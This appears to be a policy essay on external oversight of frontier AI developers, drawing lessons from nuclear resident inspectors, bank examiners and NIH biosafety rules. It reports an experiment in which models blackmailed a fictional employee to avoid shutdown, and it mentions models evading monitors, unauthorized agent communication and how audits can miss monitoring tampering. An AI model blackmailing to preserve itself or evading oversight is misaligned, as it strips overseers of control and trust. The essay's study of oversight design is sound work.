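Many people who write about AI admire Asilomar. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* argues that society must choose with AI, as it did with recombinant DNA, whether to shape the technology early or be shaped by it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a more sceptical investigation by Katja Grace, who interviewed Berg and Baltimore to check whether scientists had identified a danger in advance and acted to reduce it. They had, in the sense that they stopped work before anyone was hurt, but whether the danger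 was as large as they feared is a separate question.

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI safety levels on those of biology laboratories, which match precautions to risk, and a call in October 2026 for AI containment standards follows a similar approach. But NIH could assign a level before an experiment began, based on the species and the host, whereas an AI developer often doesn't know what a model can do until after training it. Developers also have nothing like EK2 bacteria, which tests had shown to be nearly incapable of surviving outside the laboratory, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that isolation alone can fail.

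A report by the research organization RAND compares AI with genetic engineering and three other technologies, and distinguishes between controlling physical and non-physical assets. Biologists needed laboratories, which a local committee could visit, whereas a copied model can run wherever there are enough chips. But the largest training runs still need enormous data centres, so the comparison with genetic engineering holds better for creating frontier models than for using them later.

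The greatest difference between recombinant DNA and AI oversight is funding. NIH could enforce its guidelines because universities depended on its grants, whereas AI developers raise their money from investors and customers. The US government could write similar conditions into its contracts with developers, and could follow NIH's draft by covering all of a company's models rather than only those the government buys. But a developer can give up a federal contract much more easily than a medical school can give up NIH funding. The government's stronger powers, such as the one it used in its June 2026 order to Anthropic, are too blunt for routine oversight.

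*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) uses the history of biotechnology to criticize the Asilomar AI principles, which the Future of Life Institute produced in 2017 after a meeting at the centre that hosted the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. Blue and Hogan count the principles among the industry-driven attempts to address AI's risks. The 1975 organizers kept the agenda narrow, concentrating on laboratory accidents and setting aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, which worried many members of the public more. Experts who define a problem by themselves tend to choose the part they know how to solve. Academic AI researchers could do this as easily as developers, so adding professors to a company's review would not be enough to represent the public. Cambridge's residents' board and the outside seats on biosafety committees are better models for public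 representation.

AI developers could adopt NIH's reporting deadline without settling any of these arguments. Under the current guidelines, institutions must report significant problems, violations and accidents to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. An OpenAI team noticed early signals in late May 2026, so a 30-day deadline would have fallen in late June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have judged the activity too minor to report. To limit such judgment calls, NIH's draft spells out which incidents count. The government has no grants to withdraw from AI developers, so it would probably need a law to impose such a deadline on them.

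## Resident inspectors in nuclear plants and banks

NIH's committees mostly judged written plans, but nuclear and bank regulators also station their own staff at the organizations they oversee, often for years. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's claim that embedding evaluators "has precedent in the banking industry". Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power as well. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), when METR's team moved into Anthropic in October 2026, the company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners at the largest banks to catch risks before they affect the public.

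### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, used to send inspectors from five regional offices. They spent only about 25% of their time at the sites, according to *Is It Working*, a report by Congress's auditors (LegiStorm copy). In 1974 the NRC's predecessor began a trial in which two inspectors lived near the four reactor sites they covered. The permanent programme started in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

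By December 2022 each plant had at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC had about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed the problems it recorded. They also ask employees about safety concerns and are the first to assess an accident for the NRC.

The federal regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, requires plants to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and met the site's security and radiation rules. The company must also provide them with an office. The regulation also forbids plant staff to warn each other that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. A similar rule would help AI evaluators, because a monitoring team that expects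 a test may read its alerts more carefully than usual.

Several rules are meant to keep inspectors from growing too close to the plant. They can stay at one site for at most seven years. The NRC discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors. They also inspect other sites, which the NRC says makes them more objective. Separate federal ethics rules bar them, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in companies on an NRC list that includes reactor owners. The NRC does hire people from the nuclear industry, so past ties don't automatically disqualify someone.

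Plant owners pay for inspections through fees that the NRC sets, and they can't withhold payment over a finding they dislike. The NRC posts inspection findings on its website, colour-coded by seriousness from green (least serious) to red.

The programme has had trouble matching inspectors to plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes an inspector who did very well in training on one type of reactor and was then assigned to the other type. The NRC's Inspector General also found that resident inspectors wanted more technical support. Likewise, an AI evaluator who knows how to test models for deception could be poorly suited to examining a developer's network security.

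### The industry's own inspectors

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 convinced reactor owners that one company's mistakes could ruin all of them. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. It reported that teams of INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants visit each plant about every two years. They watch the work, interview employees and give the plant a score from 1 (the best) to 5.

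INPO sends its report to the company and keeps it from the public. Chief executives learn how other companies' plants scored, which embarrasses those whose plants rank near the bottom. Scores also affect the premiums a plant pays to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the plant owners own, so a poor review costs money even if the NRC takes no action.

INPO influenced who ran the company that owned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but only after a regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticized the plant privately for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its management needed fundamental change, and the company's two top executives soon left.

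Secrecy probably makes operators more candid with their peers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the reviews are any good. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold from the public safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. The reactor's pressure was being held back by less than a centimetre of stainless steel lining that was not designed to do so. The NRC later estimated that the risk of core damage in the year before the plant shut down had been about 6 in 1,000.

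The corrosion had been growing for years while resident inspectors worked at the site, and they had seen some of the symptoms. Boric acid kept coating the air coolers, and rust clogged the filters of a radiation monitor so quickly that workers changed them every day or two instead of monthly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that inspectors knew of such signs but didn't recognize their importance or fully pass them on. The NRC's Inspector General found that in April 2000 one resident inspector had read a company report about deposits on the lid but hadn't alerted his superiors.

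The failure had several causes. Many engineers believed that dry boric acid on a hot surface did little harm. People could inspect the lid only through small openings while the reactor was off, and the owner, FirstEnergy, had repeatedly postponed cutting larger ones. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, which GAO says led to fewer inspections and questions. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the agency about past inspections of the lid.

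INPO's reviewers would have visited several times in those years, and they didn't find the cavity either. They had more operating experience than most government inspectors, but they too depended largely on what the plant's staff had recorded. INPO keeps its reports confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the reviewers noticed the symptoms and how strongly they objected.

The NRC could also have acted sooner. After finding cracked nozzles at other plants, it asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of 2001, and its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse. FirstEnergy negotiated a delay until mid-February. The Inspector General concluded that the NRC allowed the delay largely to spare the company money, but the NRC's chairman disputed this. The resident inspectors didn't make that decision, and limits on their friendships and length of posting don't address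 pressure on their superiors.

The reactor stayed shut for two years, the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, and the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution. A voluntary AI evaluator could publish a critical report about a similar deception, but it couldn't impose any of these consequences.

### Examiners inside the largest banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervises national banks. A federal statute lets its examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If a bank is acting unsafely, the OCC can order it to stop, fine it or remove its executives. The Federal Reserve has similar powers over the companies that own banks, and keeps its own teams at the largest of these companies. The banks pay for supervision through compulsory charges.

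In 2012 the head of the OCC told Congress that it had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. That year, traders in the bank's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion in the London Whale affair. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trading office's results out of standard reports to the OCC, and that the OCC was slow to notice when other reports stopped arriving. The examiners had the right to see everything but still overlooked a gap in the records. METR's records at OpenAI had a similar gap, as the first transcripts it received left out most of the relevant activity.

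The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which oversees most of Wall Street, had considered examining the same office years earlier but never did. According to the Federal Reserve's Inspector General, the New York Fed's supervision team then lost much of its knowledge of the office through staff turnover in 2011. Changing examiners often can therefore make it easier for a bank to hide a problem, even though it makes capture less likely.

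### Evidence on capture

The best-known accusation of capture came from Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in October 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed rejected the allegation and said it based personnel decisions entirely on performance.

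Segarra sued, but a judge dismissed the case in 2014, ruling that the supervisory guidance she accused Goldman of breaking was not a law or regulation of the kind the whistleblower statute covers. The court therefore never decided why she had lost her job. Later that year ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts from about 46 hours of conversations she had secretly recorded. In some, examiners were uneasy about a Goldman transaction but reluctant to press the bank on it. The recordings support her description of a timid culture better than her explanation of why she was fired.

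A 2009 review had already found the same culture. David Beim of Columbia University, who examined the New York Fed's supervision at the request of its president, found that staff feared contradicting their superiors, deferred to banks, and weakened their conclusions to reach consensus. In Segarra's account, too, the newcomer inside the bank was tougher than the managers above her, so capture evidently doesn't require years of working alongside bankers.

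Better evidence on rotation comes from smaller banks. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied banks that federal and state agencies took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Because both agencies rated the same banks under the same rules, differences between the banks couldn't explain why the agencies' ratings differed. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. States whose examiners were more lenient also had more bank failures.

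The economists found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks. The states seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. Because the study compares agencies taking turns, it can't show whether moving individual examiners from bank to bank reduces capture. But it suggests that an examiner's employer matters a great deal. Having two evaluators with different funders take turns at the same AI developer might reveal more than replacing one METR employee with another.

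Examiners can also find a problem and still fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't acted forcefully enough to make the bank fix them.

### Testing Anthropic's comparison

| Point | Resident bank examiners | METR's team at Anthropic |
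|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A statute opens all the bank's affairs to them | An agreement grants access, with exceptions |
| Headcount | About 65 from the OCC at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 | Six |
| Who chooses them | The regulator | Anthropic |
| Confidentiality | Examination reports and ratings stay secret | METR can publish, subject to narrow redactions |
| Consequences | Orders, fines and removal of executives | Publicity |

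Legal power is the largest difference. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Statutes also let a bank show its examiners legally privileged documents without losing the right to keep them from opponents in court. Anthropic has no such protection when it deals with METR, so it has a fair reason to withhold privileged material.

Jacob Krell, quoted by Global Security Mag, thinks the bank analogy works against Anthropic because large banks get bigger teams, rotating staff and "decades of examined process". The point about team size is a little unfair relative to headcount. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, or roughly 4,000 for each OCC examiner. Six evaluators would match that ratio at a company with 24,000 employees, and Anthropic is almost certainly smaller. But this calculation leaves out the Federal Reserve's team at JPMorgan. It also uses the number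 of employees to measure activity, although AI agents do much of the work that METR needs to check at Anthropic.

Anthropic chose its own evaluators, which experts told Reuters puts the evaluators' independence in doubt, according to CNA. A bank can't replace a strict examiner with a lenient one. Anthropic seems to accept the point. Its proposals for regulation include a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, which The Decoder reports is meant to prevent "evaluator shopping". The proposals would also require a developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations.

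METR's team is also less separate from the people it examines than an NRC resident would be. SE Gyges cites METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Such ties make capture more likely, though they are hard to avoid in a small field and METR deserves credit for disclosing them.

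Anthropic's scheme is clearly better for the public on only one point, confidentiality. Bank regulators keep ratings secret partly because a bad one could start a run on a bank, but secrecy also hides supervisors' mistakes until a bank fails. METR can correct a company in public, while a bank examiner who did the same to a bank could be breaking the law. In August Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR read the private version, calculated from one indicator that the factor was 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

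But publicity is a weak substitute for the other powers when a danger is urgent. A bank regulator can order a bank to stop a practice that day. If METR found that an Anthropic model was evading its monitors, METR could tell Anthropic and, after any redactions, the public, but Anthropic would decide whether to shut the model down.

### What contracts can copy and what needs law

Many of the rules for inspectors would work in a contract. Evaluators could disclose earlier relationships, give up shares in developers and leave a company after a fixed period. Anthropic already says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine. The NRC's seven-year limit would be too long in AI, because it covers almost the whole history of large language models. But the London Whale affair is a warning against replacing a whole team at once. Staggered postings of a year or two would let experienced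 evaluators train their successors.

Contracts could also make evaluators wait before taking certain jobs. Charnock and colleagues note that, for one year after leaving, certain senior bank examiners can't take paid work from a bank they supervised. They suggest similar limits on joining a developer's competitors, to protect its secrets. A ban on joining the developer itself would do more to prevent capture, but it would make recruitment harder, since evaluators already compete with developers for the same few people.

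A developer could promise unannounced checks and let evaluators take an urgent finding to its board. It could also give them a list of all its logs and monitoring systems, so the evaluators would notice if one stopped sending data. At Davis-Besse, measures like these would at least have required the company to explain in writing why the filters kept clogging and allowed an outside expert to question the explanation, though they would not have guaranteed that someone recognized the rust.

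Other features need legislation. Only a law can make every developer admit evaluators or compel employees to answer questions truthfully. NRC rules forbid plant owners to punish employees who report safety concerns to the agency. A developer could promise the same protection in a contract with an evaluator, but its employees might not be able to enforce it. With compulsory fees, evaluators would not have to rely on donors or the company's goodwill, and a regulator could assign evaluators to developers.

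Someone must also have the power to act on what evaluators find. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns first to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency. To act as a bank supervisor does, the agency would need legal authority to halt a training run or an internal deployment, and staff who understood the evaluators' report well enough to use it.

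## Proposals for a permanent shared institution

METR and Apollo work inside Anthropic and OpenAI under contracts that the companies could let lapse. During 2026 several groups proposed more lasting arrangements. Some proposals call for inspecting the companies, while others would give outsiders safer access, more computing power or a central record of incidents.

### Private auditors and four levels of assurance

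In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out a detailed plan that relies on private auditors, which could be companies or non-profits. The auditors would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether it follows the law, its own policies and the industry's best practice. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and launched the auditing non-profit AVERI, also in January, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

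The auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A developer may guard its main product well but run a riskier model internally. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came mostly from an internal model. A developer may also loosen a filter after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a well-defended API is little help if thieves can reach the weights by another route.

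Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an audit can establish.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions through an API, token probabilities and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
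| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, safety documents and interviews | Carelessness; test results chosen to look good | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
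| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-4 would suit purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if heavy investment began soon.

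Apollo's four months at OpenAI are similar to AAL-2 in length and much of the access, except that OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can question. METR's team at Anthropic has a standing presence, as at AAL-3, but it can't examine whatever it likes because it has no access to model architecture.

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and the actual costs may be higher. METR used about $400,000 worth of credits on the Hugging Face inquiry alone, as much as some entire AAL-1 audits would cost. Large developers could still afford these audits. From 2028, Illinois will require audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost such a company less than 0.2% of its revenue.

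An auditor that found a problem would recommend repairs. The company's board would get the full report and the public would get a summary. A certificate would lapse if the company changed something important, and an auditor could count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do. Auditors could not halt a model, so the pressure on companies would come from customers, insurers and government departments that refused to buy unaudited systems.

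The plan also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of public companies. It would set standards, inspect audits and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Several governments could appoint its members so that no single government controlled it. Many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

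One objection is that auditors will go easy on whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues accept that forbidding payment by results isn't enough, because an auditor may still hope for another contract. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum standard that *Frontier AI Auditing* cites for several of its rules on independence. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's conflict-of-interest checks miss recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The cooling-off periods in the January plan would deal with recent employment and could be written to cover job offers. They would not address his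 other complaint, that an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. New payment rules wouldn't solve that either, unless someone other than the developer also chose the auditor.

At least six of the 48 people who wrote the plan work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a good reason to keep auditors from dominating the body that oversees them.

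### Evaluators who stay inside the company

Charnock and colleagues focus on developers' internal use of AI. In September they recommended that embedded evaluators check at least three things: how a company monitors its agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models stay aligned from training onwards. The evaluators would work continuously because findings can quickly become outdated. Where this isn't yet possible, they would make periodic visits of no fixed length and return after serious incidents.

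Evaluators would receive any extra information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason for refusing. By contrast, OpenAI's terms for Apollo limit access to what the two organizations have agreed.

At least every three months, the evaluators would publish a detailed report with their evidence, their doubts and any recommendations the developer hadn't yet addressed. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

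A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. The company would publish the recommendations it intended to adopt, its plan for doing so and its progress. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and finally to a government agency. The paper's executive summary doesn't say who would pay for any of this.

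The public list of unaddressed recommendations may be the most useful part. Bank examiners keep their findings confidential, so Silicon Valley Bank's customers couldn't see that it had 31 unresolved findings. If an AI developer ignored a recommendation for a year, readers would see it listed in four reports.

Critics reply that a company can ignore a public list too. *Evaluating AI capabilities*, an advocacy newsletter from Torchbearer Community, summarizes co-founder Gabriel Alfour's argument that even trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them. Charnock and colleagues partly answer this with their final step, but they expect government escalation to develop later, as embedded assessments mature. Until an agency has the power to intervene, escalation stops at the company's own board.

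Quarterly reports would also be too slow for an emergency. The period that METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI lasted less than three weeks and could have fallen between two reports. Evaluators would therefore need the right to go to the board immediately.

### Common rules for secure access

RUSI's framework addresses the developers' fear that evaluators will leak or lose their secrets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including staff from AI companies. They identify seven security risks:

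- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- a jailbreak or other way round its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised login details
- access that continues longer than it should.

A matrix gives a severity rating for each of these risks under six kinds of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. The framework then suggests technical, procedural or contractual precautions for the developer, the evaluator or both to take.

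This could make refusals easier to challenge than they are now, when a company can simply cite "security". If a developer said that showing activations to an evaluator was too dangerous, the evaluator could ask which of the seven risks it meant and why the suggested precautions wouldn't be enough.

The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed models, but not government regulators. Its three aims are common terms and access tiers, shared security practices, and regular revision. Even if it achieved them, it would not settle who pays evaluators or what a developer must do after a bad finding, so it would work better as part of another scheme than as a separate institution.

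Google supported the project, and a list of risks might give developers more excuses to refuse access. But evaluators also took part, and the framework pairs risks with precautions instead of treating them as reasons to refuse. The larger weakness is that the matrix rates only the danger of granting access. Anyone using it should also consider what evaluators would miss without that access, which the four assurance levels help to show.

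### A research commons, a laboratory like CERN, or a consortium

In July the Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objected to a few companies deciding who can do frontier research. He cites an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the decision was the company's to make.

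One proposal is a research commons, where leading scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing, state-of-the-art models and support staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it. The commons would do its own research and would not inspect developers. It could still help oversight by keeping experts outside the companies and letting them repeat important experiments at a realistic scale. They could, for example, test OpenAI's explanation for its agents' unauthorized communication. If the scientists found a problem, they would publish a paper, but no developer would have to respond.

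Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, more than the cost of the University of Texas's $457 million computing facility. He accepts that a commons could not match the biggest companies' budgets, but suggests that scarcity might lead researchers to better methods. Even if it does, those methods won't reveal behaviour that appears only in models the commons can't afford to train.

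He also takes the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but in his essay he doesn't name a governing body or explain who would decide which researchers could use a dangerous model.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, offers one way to fill that gap. Its member states fund it in rough proportion to their national income and govern it through a council, while scientists from universities around the world do much of the research. An AI laboratory on this model would have steadier funding than a university project, and its researchers could study its models without depending on a company for access. Unlike CERN's findings about particles, however, findings about the laboratory's own models might not apply elsewhere, because OpenAI's models might behave quite differently. The laboratory would still need a contract or a law to examine the models that people use. CERN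 also publishes its results openly, which would be unwise for research that showed how to make a model design a pathogen.

A consortium of universities would be cheaper because it wouldn't have to train a frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let organizations with different skills form consortia, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. One university could keep the vetted staff, insurance and standing contracts, and call on others for statisticians, biologists or security specialists. Brundage and colleagues also want academics, including graduate students, to get extra training so they can earn money helping with audits. They doubt that enough disinterested auditors can be found quickly any other way.

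A consortium could ease the shortage of examiners, though it would depend on developers or regulators for access. A pooled fund like the Health Effects Institute's could pay for it. If the consortium found a serious fault, it would have the same powers as any other auditor.

### An international body for containment and incidents

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on 13 October. Reuters reports that they want an international body to set containment standards for advanced AI systems with cyber abilities and to keep a registry of significant security incidents. The registry would eventually be public. Frontier models would at first be cut off from outside networks ("air-gapped") and subject to independent oversight. The scientists want organizations to adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for governments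 to create the body.

The case for a registry is that nobody can rely on luck to bring incidents to light. The Hugging Face break-in became known because more than one organization happened to notice it (Fortune, 2026). A registry would need reports, not model weights, so developers would find it hard to argue that it endangered their models. Checking containment would require more access, because inspectors would have to see the systems that keep a model isolated.

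Reuters doesn't say who would pay for the body or what it could do to a company that broke its rules. But the scientists argue that voluntary commitments are not enough, which suggests they want governments to enforce the standards.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. Containment standards are meant to prevent engineering failures, so someone who agrees with him could still support most of the proposal. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, thinks the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems, but the Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally.

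Air-gapping has practical drawbacks. Developers want agents that use the internet, and a model tested only in isolation may behave differently once connected. Developers could first test a model against a simulated internet and then allow it limited connections. The shared institution would decide what evidence was needed for each step.

Governments already have a smaller forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Singapore and Kenya. The network was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has refocused on the science of evaluation. It could help write technical standards, but that wouldn't give it power over companies. China is not a member, so the network could not set worldwide containment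 rules by itself.

### Turning access into evidence

An institution could get all the access it wanted and still reach unreliable conclusions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. Other groups have proposed methodological standards that help answer that question.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and why the test supports the claim. Suppose a developer claims that its monitors stop dangerous agents. Evaluators plant 100 known attacks in its records, and the monitors flag 95. This is good evidence that the monitors detect those kinds of attack, but it doesn't show that they would detect a new kind or that anyone would respond to the alarm.

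Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) similarly says in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should explain what they are measuring, how they calculate it and why the measure is appropriate. Readers can then judge whether the test measures the right thing under conditions that resemble real use.

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests of deceptive behaviour for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses or control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. The best-known example is an Anthropic experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional employee who planned to shut them down. The researchers had deliberately closed off the models' other options. Aengus Lynch, who led the work, defended it as a demonstration of what the risks look like. Such a test can fairly be used for that purpose, but it can't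 show how often models would behave this way in ordinary work.

A control would make the result easier to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses blackmail in 30 of 100 runs when it is threatened with shutdown. If it also does so in 28 of 100 otherwise identical runs without the threat, the threat probably doesn't explain the blackmail. An evaluator who ran only the first 100 might recommend the wrong remedy.

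Agents are harder to test than chatbots. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many existing methods are poorly suited to systems that act on their own over time. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) advises evaluators to examine everything an agent did, because it may have reached the right answer by a shortcut. The software that reads the long records of these actions also needs testing, as METR learned at OpenAI. Such work is expensive. Evaluating several agents on one benchmark, ExploitBench, cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits.

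A permanent institution could also make companies' results comparable by giving every model the same number of attempts at a test. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives examples of how this number varies now. On one mathematics test, OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 attempts for its o1 model but only eight for its successor, o3. Anthropic has switched between averaging five and ten trials on a science test.

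Abdu and Jacobs (2026, Yale Journal of Law & Technology) warn that the companies that make and sell AI also play a large part in designing and promoting the evaluations used to govern it. If developers write the standards, even rigorous auditors may end up answering questions that suit the developers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* asks auditors to record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, and to document their work so that another team could repeat it. Embedded evaluators may find the first rule awkward because they have to follow unexpected leads. They could explore freely until they found a possible fault, then write down a test for it and run it on records they had not yet examined.

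Better methods won't remove all the uncertainty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the settings researchers test. A report should therefore state where its conclusions stop applying, even if a regulator would prefer a simple pass or fail.

### Where the designs conflict

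Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors for most work because such auditors can pay higher salaries than governments and change their methods faster. But a public body can compel a company to cooperate and can act on what it finds. Private teams could do the examinations while an agency decides how to respond. Even *Frontier AI Auditing* describes AAL-4 as likely to need government involvement. A government can be captured or change its mind, however, as British testers discovered in September. This is the best argument for giving several governments a say over the body that oversees the auditors.

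Whether to have one institution or several depends on the task. An incident registry works best if there is only one, because someone has to notice when the same failure occurs at several companies. For audits, a second opinion is valuable. If two auditors each had a 30% chance of missing a fault, and their mistakes were unrelated, there would be a 9% chance that both missed it. Two auditors using the same tests would do less well. But having several auditors lets a developer shop for a lenient one, so someone else should assign them.

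The designs differ most on publication. Under *Frontier AI Auditing*, the company could write the public summary itself, with the auditor confirming that it was fair. The company could also repair faults before the report came out, so readers might never learn how serious the faults had been. Charnock and colleagues would have the evaluators write a detailed public report. Their approach is better for holding a company to account, provided that the evaluators withhold technical details of a weakness until it is repaired. The same applies to the scientists' registry.

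Developers' fees are the easiest money to raise, but they give auditors a reason to please the developers they audit. Pooling the money weakens that incentive. If AAL-3 audits cost $5 million a year each, auditing six developers would cost $30 million a year, a little more than twice the Health Effects Institute's annual income. A compulsory charge based on revenue could raise this amount. Donations or a voluntary pool could start sooner but would be less secure.

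### What has been tried

Parts of these designs were already in use by early December 2026, though none existed in full.

| Design | Tried so far | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Private auditing | Short tests at about AAL-1; Apollo's pilot has some features of AAL-2 | AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits; the auditor of auditors |
| Continuous embedded assessment | Two short visits; METR's standing team at Anthropic | Regular quarterly reports; escalation to a government agency with power to act |
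| RUSI's access framework | Individual precautions, such as company-issued hardware and work on site | Shared access tiers across the industry |
| Research commons | Smaller academic computing centres | Konwinski's shared centre with frontier-scale computing |
| International body | A network of ten members working on evaluation science | Worldwide containment standards and an incident registry |

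Trials so far have mostly shown that outsiders can enter a company, examine sensitive material and find faults. They provide much less evidence about what happens when a company rejects a serious finding. A pilot could test this before any new law passes. The developer would agree in advance to suspend the affected internal deployment if evaluators reported a specified kind of failure, such as a monitor missing most planted attacks. The suspension would last until a second team had checked the repair.
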